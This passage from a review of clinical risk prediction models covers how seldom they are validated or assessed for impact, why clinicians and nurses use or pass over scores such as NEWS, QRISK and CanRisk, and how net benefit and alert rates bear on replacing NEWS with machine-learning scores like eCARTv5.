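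Models published in 2020 had little time to be externally validated, so the team used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each article only for the years in which they could observe it. The estimated probability of external validation was 13% within five years and 16% within ten (95% confidence interval 8% to 23%).

Impact assessments were much rarer. Only one of the 109 articles led to any, and its two assessments appeared six and eight years later. Both linked the model to recommendations for managing patients and reported favourable results, but their study design was weak, in the same category as simple before-and-after comparisons. The probability of an impact assessment within ten years was 1% (0% to 4%).

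Only 37 of the 109 articles gave the model's full formula. Models published in a usable form, such as a full formula or a points score, were validated at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.25, 95% confidence interval 1.60 to 11.2). Neither the size of the original sample nor the reporting of accuracy figures made a clear difference. The team had not planned this analysis in advance.

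In an earlier follow-up, *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2015) also found little validation. They traced 127 new models and found an external validation for 32 (25%). The median change in AUC was −0.05. According to the title of a letter in reply, only models that are "worth it" need external validation. This objection is reasonable, because leaving a model untested does not harm patients if it duplicates an existing one or predicts poorly, provided that nobody is using it.

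### Models in use without evidence

Some clinicians use untested models. Arshi and colleagues sent a survey about each of the 109 articles, trying up to five authors per article and sending reminders. They received answers for 34 articles (31%). For 17 of these, respondents said that clinicians had used the model in ordinary care, outside research. The table compares those 17 articles with the whole group.

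| | All 109 articles | 17 with a model used in care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of patients | 305 | 515 |
| Median AUC, where reported | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Calibration reported | 31 (28%) | 4 (24%) |
| External validation in the original article | 14 (13%) | 2 (12%) |
| External validation afterwards | 18 (17%) | 4 (24%) |
| Impact assessment | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Mention in a guideline or consensus statement | 9 (8%) | 4 (24%) |

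Only four of the 17 models had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact assessment. Even counting the tests in the original articles, at most six had any published external validation. This is hard to reconcile with healthy scepticism, because doctors who insisted on evidence would not have used most of these models.

In the reported figures, the models used in care were no more accurate than the rest, and one had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. Only seven of the 17 articles gave an AUC, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.80 may mean nothing. Externally validated models had 2.7 times the odds of use, but this estimate is just as uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (0.40 to 22) is compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

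Markowetz (2024) makes the common claim, in *All models are wrong and yours are useless*, that most published models never reach patients. This may well be true, but it can imply that better evidence would bring those models into use. The survey points to a second problem: some clinics use models without waiting for better evidence. More external validation would make those clinics safer. It would do less for the many models that already have respectable accuracy figures and still go unused, if clinicians have other reasons for passing them over.

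Clinician engagement might partly explain why models are used without evidence, since a doctor who builds a model can start using it before anyone else tests it. Eleven of the 17 articles used data from a single centre. But half of the models were in use at five or more sites, and a quarter at 347 or more, so doctors using their own models can't be the whole explanation. Arshi and colleagues do not report which models had clinicians among their developers.

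Seventeen out of 34 is a poor estimate of the share of published models in use, because there was no reply for the other 75 articles. The share would be 16% if none of those articles had a model in use and 84% if all of them did. It is probably below half, since authors whose models are in use have more reason to answer. Articles with and without replies were similar in quality, validation and AUC, but that doesn't show that their models were equally likely to be in use.

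Some authors may also have exaggerated in their answers, while others may not have known who was using a points score they had published ten years earlier. The survey defined use as consistent clinical use, now or in the past, in the patients the model was meant for. This is close to adoption, but it includes models that clinics have since abandoned, and it doesn't show whether the predictions changed any decisions.

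The count of validations may be too low. Earlier research found that citation searches in these databases had a sensitivity of between 20% and 54%, although Arshi and colleagues used two databases and checked references by hand. Hospitals may also have tested a model on their own patients without publishing the result. The study therefore found that most of these models lacked published evidence of validation, which still leaves other hospitals without evidence to rely on.

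### Machine learning, and models already in hospitals

The cohort contained only regression models, but reviews of machine learning in intensive care have found a similar shortage of testing. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found that 84 of 572 studies (14.7%) included external validation. On average, the AUC was 0.037 lower in the external data. Most of these tests were limited in scope, because 83% of the validated studies relied on one or both of the same two public American databases.

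External validation seldom led to use. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, graded 1,263 studies from 2020 to 2024 by how close they had come to routine care. They classed 302 (24%) as having reached external validation and only 25 (2%) as having gone on to put a model into a clinical setting. In five of those 25, staff could not see the model's results. No study had fully integrated a model into practice. The review did not follow individual models over time, so it could have missed some that hospitals adopted later.

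The choice of outcome may partly explain which models get past validation. About a third of the studies that stopped at validation or earlier predicted death, but none of the 25 that went further did. Most of those 25 analysed images or video, or predicted complications. A warning about a particular complication gives staff something to look for or prevent, which APACHE's predicted risk of death does not.

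The shortage of testing in practice has continued into 2026. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, covered 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found no prospective study of clinical impact. In an editorial from the same month, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to calling the gap a "lag", since many researchers never planned to go beyond testing on old data. Wyatt and Altman had similarly written in 1995 that some developers seemed to want only a journal article.

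*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56 models that hospitals or clinics had already put into use. Only 27% had been externally validated, which is close to the 24% in Arshi and colleagues' survey and doesn't depend on authors' replies. Some form of impact assessment existed for 68%, far more than in the cohort. But teams that write about putting a model into use usually report some result, and the count included retrospective checks, pilots and user satisfaction surveys. Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic randomised trials, which test a tool under everyday conditions, and warn that models that failed after launch may never have been written up.

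Multidisciplinary teams had built 43% of the 56 models. Two hospital groups accounted for about a quarter of the models, and both had set up teams of clinicians, data scientists and records-system specialists that met frequently. This suggests that such teams help models reach hospitals, but the review can't confirm it without a comparison group of models that never did. The articles did not name an intended user for 17 models, and only one model was specifically for nurses.

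## Interviews and ward observation: why clinicians pass over a score

The follow-up studies counted which models reached practice but did not examine why clinicians pass over usable scores. Other researchers have put that question to clinicians in interviews, focus groups and surveys, and a few have observed work on the wards. The reasons clinicians give are similar across studies, but they match what nurses do during a shift less closely.

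### The list of barriers

Cowley and colleagues gathered the barriers that earlier studies had reported and sorted them by whether they affect what clinicians know, believe or do. The table lists the main ones.

| Group | Barriers |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Not knowing that the score exists; having too many scores to choose from; not understanding what such scores are for; forgetting to use it |
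| Attitudes | Believing that scores threaten autonomy, oversimplify, make doctors lazy or suit only beginners; trusting clinical judgement more; doubting that the result would change a decision; remembering a patient whom the score wrongly cleared |
| Behaviour | Finding the score slow or complicated; lacking the data it needs; noticing that an important predictor is missing; having no time, support or payment for it; fearing a lawsuit |

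The list includes many reasons but doesn't show how common each one is, so a complaint from a single interview looks as important as one that half of all doctors share. The individual studies give a better idea of how much each reason matters.

### Not knowing the score, or having no use for the answer

Many clinicians have never heard of the score they are supposed to use. Archer, Stutzin Donoso and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the barriers to and facilitators of implementing CanRisk in primary care*, cite a survey of 400 British family doctors in which over 85% did not know of the two cancer prediction tools that clinical guidelines mentioned at the time. Guidelines also recommend many models. A review cited by Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding clinical prediction models as ‘innovations’*, counted 58 across 243 guidelines relevant to family practice.

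In 2014, Brown and colleagues emailed a survey to 956 family doctors in north-west England, all of them trainers or trainees, and 138 replied. Each chose up to three barriers to using risk scores, with 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. Not knowing which score to use came fourth, with 103 of a possible 414 points. Most of the doctors (91%) wanted more training.

Telling clinicians about a score may not be enough. The Ottawa Ankle Rule is one of the most popular rules in medicine, yet Cowley and colleagues report that a broad educational campaign for it had no effect on how many ankles doctors X-rayed.

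Doctors also pass over scores that don't help them decide anything. After the survey, Brown and colleagues held two focus groups of nine clinicians each. Almost all said they were more likely to use a score linked to an action, such as QRISK, which estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke and helps clinicians decide who should take a statin. They found the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that grades depression, less useful, though some repeated it to see whether a patient was improving.

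A score can be linked to an action without a written protocol. Binuya, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, interviewed 16 Dutch clinicians who treat breast cancer. One used PREDICT, a free online model that estimates survival with and without further treatment, when women with side effects from hormone therapy wondered whether to stop. If the model showed that the drug added only 2% to ten-year survival, the decision was easy. Here the estimate helped with a choice that the patient and her doctor already had to make.

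A ward alert, by contrast, arrives without anyone asking for it. *Health Care Professionals and Data Scientists' Perspectives on a Machine Learning System* (Seringa, Hirata and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in Portugal with ten clinicians and three data scientists about a model to predict when heart failure will get worse. Several wanted a set response for each level of risk. One doctor suggested a call from a specialist nurse at the lowest level, a day-hospital visit at the next and the medical team at the highest.

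### Time and data entry

Lack of time was the top barrier in the survey by Brown and colleagues, with 163 points. The problem can be large, and CanRisk, a free website, is an example. It runs BOADICEA, a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her family history, genes, lifestyle and other factors. British guidelines recommend the model, and most worried women see a family doctor or practice nurse first, but these clinicians carry out under 1% of the CanRisk calculations in the UK.

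Archer and colleagues asked eight family doctors and eight nurses, from five practices in the east of England, to enter details of two invented patients into CanRisk and then interviewed them. Time was one of the main barriers. The average appointment in British general practice lasts 10.9 minutes, and participants doubted whether staff could complete a calculation and counsel the patient in that time. They found the website easy to navigate, so a better layout would not solve the problem. They suggested asking patients to enter some of the information beforehand, and using the tool in appointments about contraception or hormone replacement, where breast cancer risk already comes up. Many also said that practices would need payment to use it proactively.

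Even so, clinicians who use a tool also complain about time. In *Use of the BOADICEA Web Application in clinical practice*, a survey of clinicians in several countries about an earlier website for the same model, 62% said that data entry took too long. Only 9% thought the model lacked scientific support. If users and non-users make the same complaint, time can't be the whole reason that some clinicians don't use a tool. Use probably depends on whether the appointment has room for the work, and specialist genetics services account for about half of all CanRisk calculations.

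A few extra inputs may do little to deter clinicians from using a quick tool. Khan, Bolas and Mahmud (2025), in *Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools*, interviewed 22 clinicians, 15 of them liver specialists, about the VOCAL-Penn score, which estimates the risk that a patient with cirrhosis will die or go into liver failure after surgery. The clinicians wanted efficiency, accessibility, transparency, accuracy and generalisability (evidence that the score works for patients like theirs). By efficiency they meant a few clear inputs and an answer in under a minute. VOCAL-Penn takes about a minute and has over 15,000 users a year, even though it needs nine inputs and the three older scores the paper compares it with need between four and six.

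Clinicians disagree about whether the electronic record should do the calculation for them. Family doctors ranked poor integration with the record third among their barriers, with 147 points, and several VOCAL-Penn interviewees wanted the score built in. The Dutch cancer clinicians were divided. One preferred to enter the data by hand to try out different values, and another worried that a number stored in the record would become "kind of ground truth". An oncologist who opens the same bookmarked website for one well-defined decision has less to gain from automation than a family doctor who sees a different problem every ten minutes.

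### Doubts about what goes in

Clinicians often distrust the data more than the formula. VOCAL-Penn requires the patient's ASA class, a grade of general health that anaesthetists assign before surgery. Khan and colleagues interviewed one clinician, not an anaesthetist, who had to look up the definitions and was still unsure whether a patient was a two or a three. Others pointed out that the score was derived from data on military veterans, few of whom were women. In *Evaluating clinician acceptability of the prototype CanRisk tool*, a practice nurse asked how accurate the result could be if she and the patient were guessing at the family history. She feared sending a woman to hospital as high risk, only for the specialists to say that her risk was low.

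Automatic tools need no extra data entry, but they depend on what someone has already entered. For *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 English family doctors whose software interrupted them with a prompt when a patient's record implied a risk of 2% or more of any of six cancers. The software reads symptoms that doctors have coded, and the doctors said they mostly coded symptoms they already thought important. As a result, the prompt often appeared for patients they were already investigating. It could easily miss a patient with diarrhoea, which one doctor said nobody codes regularly.

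Clinicians seem to worry less about being unable to see into the formula than Wyatt and Altman expected. Few of the Dutch cancer clinicians wanted to know the algorithm, but they did want to know which patients the model was for, what each input meant and where the data came from. However, most were thinking of PREDICT, which their colleagues already used, and some of the liver specialists objected to "black box" tools. Developers could find out about many of these doubts by asking clinicians before choosing the variables.

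### Autonomy and confidence in one's own judgement

In the survey by Brown and colleagues, family doctors gave the idea that scores undermine professionalism 4 points out of 414, the fewest of any listed barrier. They gave 42 points to the objection that scores add nothing to clinical judgement. Yet 65% of the same doctors believed that family doctors could regularly predict outcomes better than a model.

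The focus groups talked much more about professionalism. Some participants felt that scores reduced complex skills to a shortcut, or that an average from a large population was of little use in judging the patient in front of them. This difference could mean that doctors are reluctant to tick a box that makes them look vain, or that an hour's conversation makes a minor irritation seem more important than it is.

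The doctors with the cancer prompts described a similar loss of control. One told Burns and colleagues that it was like having "almost three heads", because the doctor had to consider the computer, the patient and their own judgement. Others were unsure who was responsible if they dismissed the warning. Doctors can choose when to look up a score, but not when a prompt interrupts the consultation.

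Doctors' confidence in their own judgement also varies by subject. Family doctors in the focus groups used scores where they felt their knowledge was weak and skipped them where they felt it was strong. One doctor, who had been qualified for ten years, was happy to assess depression without the PHQ-9 but would trust a score over personal judgement in less familiar areas. In the BOADICEA survey, 22% of respondents thought their own judgement was at least as good as the model's, and about half said its estimates would not change how they managed a patient's risk.

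This confidence is sometimes misplaced, but a survey can't show which doctors are right to be confident. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians, compared with a model, substantially overestimated the risk of death after coronary bypass surgery.

When a score conflicted with their judgment, some doctors left it out of the notes. A trainee in one of the focus groups described older women whose legs are always swollen and who would get a high Wells score (an estimate of the chance of a clot in a leg vein) on any day. The trainee was sure that they had no clot and didn't write the score down. Others recorded a low score as legal protection but avoided calculating one that they expected to be high and wrong. Doctors also tended not to mention a score to the hospital if it weakened the case for a referral. Anyone studying only the written scores would therefore find more agreement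 between doctors and scores than there is.

### How breast cancer clinicians ranked the factors

After their interviews, Binuya and colleagues surveyed 146 Dutch clinicians, who rated from 0 to 10 how important each factor was in deciding to start using a model. The table shows selected median ratings from the 137 who used models.

| Factor | Median rating | Range of the middle half |
| --- | --- | --- |
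| Available as an online tool | 9 | 8–10 |
| Free to use | 9 | 8–10 |
| Clinically useful | 9 | 8–10 |
| Built on reliable data | 9 | 8–10 |
| Clear about which patients it is for | 9 | 8–9 |
| Used by colleagues | 8 | 8–9 |
| Externally validated | 8 | 7–9 |
| Good discrimination | 8 | 7–8 |
| Good calibration | 8 | 7–8 |
| Included in clinical guidelines | 8 | 7–8 |
| Estimates match gut feeling | 7 | 5–8 |
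| Formal regulatory approval | 7 | 5–8 |
| Built into the electronic record | 6 | 3–8 |
| Available as a phone app | 5 | 2–7 |

Binuya and colleagues conclude that practical factors such as access and cost outweigh methodological rigour. The clinicians' ratings support this only weakly. Reliable data scored as high as free access, and the gap between access and calibration was one point. The clinicians also rated each item separately, so they never had to choose between an accurate model that costs money and a less accurate one that is free.

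The ratings show that these clinicians cared little whether the model was in the electronic record or on a phone. Nurse specialists cared more about regulatory approval than doctors did (a median rating of 8, against 5 or 6), and clinicians in general hospitals cared more than those in academic centres about whether insurers would pay for the tests a model requires.

### How Danish nurses used NEWS

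Most of these studies concern doctors who can choose whether to open a tool. Ward nurses have less choice, because their hospitals require an early warning score for every patient. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* (Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2023) covers 15 wards in six Danish hospitals. In 2019 Langkjaer, a nurse herself, spent 180 hours following 32 nurses on day and evening shifts, asking questions as they worked and taking field notes.

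The nurses did use NEWS. At the start of a shift they looked up each patient's current and earlier scores and the time of the next measurement, and wrote these on a piece of paper, which they kept in a pocket and used to plan the day. They also went to the bedside for scheduled measurements, where they could learn things the score doesn't include. While taking the blood pressure of a man who had had surgery, one nurse asked how he was, learned that he was in pain and had slept badly, and offered him more painkillers.

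When the nurses were busy, they sometimes had someone else take the measurements. In an emergency department, a nurse added the next assessment to a nursing student's task list, and the student took the measurements. On some wards, students or healthcare assistants normally took them. They can record a breathing rate correctly without recognising what it means, and the nurse misses the conversation with the patient at the bedside.

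The nurses also adapted the timing of measurements. Some wards followed the protocol to the minute, while others measured everyone at fixed hours. Nurses often took more measurements than the protocol required, for instance when something about a patient worried them, and sometimes put one off to help someone to the toilet. One nurse said she did not always follow the protocol because it did not always make sense. On a neurology ward with several high-scoring patients, the staff were used to acute illness and a high score did not alarm them. Such experience affected whether nurses called a doctor or dealt with the problem themselves.

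Some of the hospitals used a version of the score, the Individual Early Warning Score, that lets nurses subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6 on their own judgement (a randomised trial has compared it with NEWS). One nurse took 2 points off the score of a patient with a chronic illness and so avoided a call to the doctor that she considered pointless. Another added points to warn her colleagues that she was worried. But on some wards nobody changed a score. A nurse in orthopaedic surgery feared that if he lowered a score and the patient got worse before the next check, he would be held responsible.

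### Missed measurements and late calls

Following the protocol involves several duties, and a ward can do some well and others badly. Petersen, Rasmussen and Rydahl-Hansen (2017), in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, asked Danish nurses about three of them: measuring on time, calling a junior doctor and calling the medical emergency team.

Staff may get the score wrong before anyone has to act on it. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* describes a simulation in which only 11% of nurses trained in the Modified Early Warning Score calculated it correctly. The training may still have helped, since 53% of the trained nurses measured the breathing rate, compared with 25% of the others. Downey, Tahir and colleagues (2017), in *Strengths and limitations of Early Warning Scores*, reviewed 232 studies, including one in which 19 paramedics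 volunteered to use a score on 1,932 patients but often failed to calculate or record it, or got it wrong.

Workload is one reason clinicians pass over a score. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* describes wards on the Kenyan coast with few nurses and many patients, where the nurses did not have enough time for charting. A protocol that requires more frequent measurements for sicker patients adds the most work on the wards that are already busiest.

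Staff may not respond even when the score is correct. Besides wrong totals, Kolic and colleagues found an inadequate clinical response in 25.9% of cases. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* suggests how this happens. On one ward, the observer met a nurse who did not know that her patient had a high score, and others who had taken no action because the reading was "usual for the patient". If an abnormal score stayed unchanged, nurses did not always call again. On another ward, the coordinator kept a folder with every patient's score and a note of what staff had done about it. The two wards used the score very differently, so the score can't be the only cause of a poor response.

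*Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest*, a 2024 retrospective study, describes the most serious failures. About a third of the patients had shown abnormal vital signs that called for an urgent assessment before their hearts stopped. In 24 cases no such assessment took place. In 20 cases NEWS2 had not reached its trigger, and half of those patients had a new or growing need for oxygen, which the score hardly reflects once a patient is on any oxygen.

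### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many that needed no action. A nurse spends a few minutes on each false alarm and learns to expect that the next is probably false too. Eventually she may respond late, or not at all, to a real one.

Gonem and colleagues cite over 35 NEWS2 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital, or about ten a day on a full 30-bed ward. The Birmingham figures showed that death or intensive care seldom follows within a day, even at scores of 7 or more. Gonem and colleagues warn that if senior nurses filter the alerts to protect doctors, the burden shifts to the nurses.

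Direct evidence of alert fatigue is harder to find. One family doctor who used the cancer prompts predicted that "after a while you'd be like, what?", but had only recently started using them. A low response rate on a ward isn't proof either, because staff who are good at sorting alerts also leave most of them unanswered. Staff with alert fatigue would miss real alerts along with false ones, but the nurses in Nottingham responded more often to patients whose need for oxygen had just risen, which looks more like sorting.

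A low score may also put patients at risk by reassuring staff. In the cardiac arrest study, staff failed to assess patients more often when NEWS2 had not triggered than when it had. The study can't prove that reassurance was the reason, but alert fatigue would not produce this pattern. A hospital that raised its threshold to reduce alerts might make this problem worse.

### Where the two kinds of evidence differ

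The Danish researchers studied the same two scores through both focus groups and fieldwork in the same year. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (2021) reports six focus groups in which nurses called the scores meaningful but were frustrated by their inflexibility. The fieldwork shows that many nurses were already bending the rules. The focus groups' main findings concern teamwork, professional development, the nurse's clinical eye and the fear of making mistakes. They do not include handing the measurements to a student, which Langkjaer and colleagues regard as a risk to patients. Nurses may not think to mention something that is routine on their ward.

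Surveys can also make a score look easier than it is. Downey and colleagues cite surveys in which staff found NEWS easy to use and said it did not increase their workload. Yet totals were wrong for nearly a fifth of patients, which suggests that people can find a score easy and still get it wrong.

A larger problem is who agrees to take part. Only 14.4% of the family doctors answered the survey by Brown and colleagues. Burns and colleagues recruited 18 of the 70 doctors they invited, and acknowledge that their sample lacks doctors who had not engaged with the software. Of the 22 clinicians in the VOCAL-Penn study, 18 already knew the score. The study had no unsuccessful score for comparison, so the interviews can't show that VOCAL-Penn's five features caused its success. VOCAL-Penn itself includes the subjective input that some of its users disliked.

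In the Dutch survey, 94% of the respondents used models. Four of the nine who didn't were radiologists, who said that prediction models had little to do with their work. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about clinicians who could use a model but refuse to.

Interviewees may also be discussing a tool they have never used with real patients. The clinicians in the CanRisk study entered details of invented patients during a video call, and the Portuguese experts discussed a system that did not yet exist. Their comments are useful for design, but neither group was working in a busy clinic or receiving alerts. Doctors who cite a lack of time may also be giving the most acceptable of several reasons.

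Observation has weaknesses too. The Danish nurses knew they were being watched. If that made them follow the protocol more closely, ordinary practice departs from it even more than the field notes suggest. Local research staff had recruited the nurses, most of whom were in their twenties with less than five years' experience, and Langkjaer saw each one only once and never at night. The researchers didn't track what happened to the patients, so they can't say whether the nurse who delayed a measurement to help someone to the toilet did any harm.

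### When passing over a score is good judgement

Not using a score can be a reasonable response to a weak tool, although researchers usually describe it as a barrier to remove. Torvik and colleagues argue that a score must add something to what is already clinically evident and must lead to an action, and that otherwise it may only distract. Ward scores often add nothing to what clinicians can already see. In a study covered by the review of rapid response systems, nurses saw that a patient was getting worse and only then used the Modified Early Warning Score to put a number on it, which may have helped them persuade a doctor.

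There is also little evidence that the scores help patients. Cowley and colleagues cite an evaluation of 434 prediction rules for primary care, of which only 12 had been through an impact assessment. A family doctor who ignores one of the others has no proof that using it would help patients. Scott and colleagues found no evidence that NEWS reduced deaths in the few studies that had a comparison group.

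But clinicians can't always tell when their own judgement is good enough. Langkjaer and colleagues cite a Danish study from before NEWS in which one in five ward patients developed abnormal vital signs. These patients were three times as likely as others to die within 30 days, and in half the cases the nurses did not know about the abnormal signs. Cowley and colleagues describe a rule for patients with suspected heart attacks. Doctors who overruled it, or never consulted it, gave unnecessary care to more healthy patients than they would have if they had always followed it.

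A fair test compares the score's predictions with clinicians' own predictions for the same patients. Cowley and colleagues report that some researchers want this comparison done before any impact study. It may not show that either is better overall. One review of such comparisons concluded that clinicians and rules differ mainly in where they set the threshold for action, so the better choice depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

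The case for ignoring a score also depends on someone experienced having looked at the patient. A nurse who has just spoken to a man with lung disease has good reason not to call a doctor about a high score that is usual for him. If a student took the measurements and the nurse only saw the total on a screen, she has much less evidence for that decision.

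## Retrospective comparisons: whether newer models are better enough to switch

A hospital that already uses NEWS needs a reason to replace it. Developers of newer models usually offer a higher AUC, which they get by running the new model and the old score on the same stored records. But to switch, staff have to learn a new score, engineers have to connect the software, and the ward has to give up a score it shares with ambulance crews and other hospitals. Whether the gain justifies switching depends mostly on how the alerts would change, which an AUC doesn't measure.

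### From AUC to alerts

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on its wards and 20 of them will deteriorate within a day. A model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of the 20. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 980 stable patients, or 98. Staff get 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are right. Most are wrong because stable patients outnumber the rest by 49 to 1. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were going to deteriorate, the same model would give 107 alerts, and 8 of them (7%) would be right.

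The AUC summarises how a model ranks patients across every possible cutoff, but a ward acts at one or two cutoffs. A new model can gain much of its AUC by separating very low-risk patients from those at slightly higher risk, even if both groups stay below the cutoff and get the same routine checks.

The ranking of two scores can also depend on the cutoff. *Partial VOROS* (2025) re-analyses the accuracy curves of three scores from 362,926 stays in seven Connecticut hospitals, where 4.6% of patients died or moved to intensive care within a day of a score. The original comparison found that NEWS outperformed NEWS2 and the Rothman Index, a commercial score, but the curves cross. NEWS2 did best for a hospital that could answer few alerts and needed a large share of them to be right. If such a hospital would accept more false alerts, the Rothman Index found more of the deteriorating patients. NEWS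 was best once staff could respond to more than 5% of cases.

A hospital therefore needs to know how many alerts its staff can answer before judging which score is better. *Using workload capacity indicators* (2026) recommends plotting the alert rate beside the usual accuracy figures. It reports 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days for NEWS2, depending on the threshold, and 4.1 to 18 for Between the Flags, an Australian system. The NEWS2 figure is far below the 35 that Gonem and colleagues cite, so a hospital would do better to count its own alerts than to use a published rate.

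### Net benefit

Net benefit combines correct and false alerts in one figure. For n patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives, the formula is:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a clinician thinks a response is worthwhile. A doctor who would see a patient at a 5% risk, but not at 4%, accepts 19 unnecessary visits for each necessary one. Each false alarm is therefore weighted at 1/19 of a correct alert, which is the value of p/(1 − p) when p is 5%.

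For the model above, the net benefit is 16/1,000 − (98/1,000) × 0.05/0.95, which is equivalent to finding about 10.8 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The table compares this with two possible improvements and with reviewing everybody.

| Policy | Alerts per 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | Positive predictive value | Net benefit per 1,000 at p = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
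| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 114 | 16 | 14% | 10.8 |
| Sensitivity 85%, specificity 90% | 115 | 17 | 15% | 11.8 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 65 | 16 | 25% | 13.4 |
| Review every patient | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | −31.6 |

Raising the specificity finds no additional patients, but it halves the false alarms, which in this example is worth more than finding one more patient.

Net benefit depends on p. A busier ward might respond only at a risk of 10% or higher, which would reduce the first model's net benefit to 5.1 per 1,000. At a threshold of 14%, which equals the model's positive predictive value, its net benefit would be about zero. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. The formula leaves out the cost of buying a model and collecting its data, and it assumes that someone responds to each alert.

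### Two million Danish admissions

The largest comparison of this kind, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023. It tests how well NEWS and three alternatives predicted death within 24 hours.

| Score | What it uses | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |
| NEWS | The usual measurements | 0.902 |
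| DEWS | NEWS-Light with age and sex | 0.908 |
| XGB-EWS | Vital signs, age, sex, blood tests and medical history, combined by gradient boosting | 0.932 |

The machine-learning model, XGB-EWS, ranked patients best, and its confidence interval did not overlap with that of NEWS. But its largest advantage in net benefit at any threshold the researchers considered was 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients. If that held for every admission, it would mean about 390 more patients correctly identified over the five years, or roughly five per hospital per year. The model would save fewer lives than that, because some patients die no matter how early staff find them.

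The choice of outcome explains some of this. Few ward patients die within a day, so no model could add many correct identifications per 10,000. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* tests a score that adds age and sex, which every hospital already has, to NEWS. It was tested in emergency departments, where about 24 patients in 1,000 later died in hospital. At a threshold of 5%, the new score would identify 15% more of those deaths than NEWS without adding false positives. That is between 3 and 4 more patients per 1,000, a much larger gain than the Danish one.

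The Danish averages also combine different gains for low-risk and high-risk patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in The Lancet Digital Health, which covers slightly fewer admissions and puts the largest overall gain at 1.9 per 10,000. The machine-learning model gained 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

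Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. But a gain of 78 per 10,000 is less than one patient in a hundred, and under the NEWS protocol every patient who scores 7 should already be getting an emergency assessment. A second warning about the same patient helps only if it changes what staff do, such as which patient an overstretched team sees first.

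A more practical reason to measure less is to save staff time. The Danish researchers estimate that NEWS-Light, which leaves out blood pressure and temperature, would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or 98 full-time posts a year. Overall, it lost at most 1.7 correct identifications per 10,000, but Yesil reports a loss of 60.2 per 10,000 in patients scoring 7 or more, against 0.1 in those scoring below 5. Staff need all the measurements to know which group a patient is in, so NEWS-Light could at most replace some of the repeat checks on patients who have already scored low. The researchers want a trial that randomises groups of patients to NEWS or NEWS-Light before anyone switches.

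The machine-learning model's 0.03 advantage in AUC over NEWS might not last at another hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that the AUC of intensive care models fell when they were moved to new hospitals. The average fall would be enough to eliminate the advantage, and about half of the models lost more than 0.05. A simple score can lose accuracy too, but it has fewer inputs that another hospital might record differently. Drift can also erode the advantage after launch.

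### The case for eCARTv5

The best evidence for switching is for eCARTv5, the model with the most commercial backing. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) reports a test on 1.77 million admissions to 21 American hospitals that had not supplied data for the model. The model uses 97 variables, including trends in vital signs and notes by nurses and respiratory therapists. Its AUC for predicting death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS.

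The developers also published results at the cutoffs hospitals use, and these results are more informative. The fourth column of the table follows from the third.

| Score and cutoff | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alerts per correct alert | Median warning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEWS, 5 or more | 49.7% | 5.4% | 19 | 17 hours |
| eCARTv5, 93 or more | 51.8% | 9.0% | 11 | 16 hours |
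| NEWS, 7 or more | 28.0% | 9.9% | 10 | 3 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 or more | 38.6% | 14.2% | 7 | 5 hours |

At the lower cutoffs, eCARTv5 found about as many deteriorations as NEWS with 40% fewer alerts, a difference a nurse would notice. At the higher cutoffs, it found more deteriorations, with fewer false alarms for each one. The developers did not calculate net benefit, but the table allows a rough estimate. At the higher cutoffs, with p at 5%, net benefit is about 26 for eCARTv5 and 15 for NEWS per 100 scores that preceded a deterioration.

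This result favors machine learning much more than the Danish one, probably in part because the two studies predicted different outcomes. A patient who will die within a day usually has very abnormal vital signs, which NEWS already detects well. Transfer to intensive care depends more on blood tests, the hospital's usual practice and what doctors have already decided. The eCARTv5 study could not separate planned transfers from unexpected ones, so some of the model's correct predictions may be of transfers that a doctor had already arranged.

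At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained US Food and Drug Administration clearance for eCART on the basis of this study. This doesn't prove bias, and the team also ran the model on live data from another 205,946 admissions, where its AUC was 0.828. But there are small signs that the team interpreted its results generously. The text describes eCARTv5 as consistently better than the previous version, although in the published results for stored records from the largest of the three health systems, the older version scored slightly higher (0.812 against 0.807).

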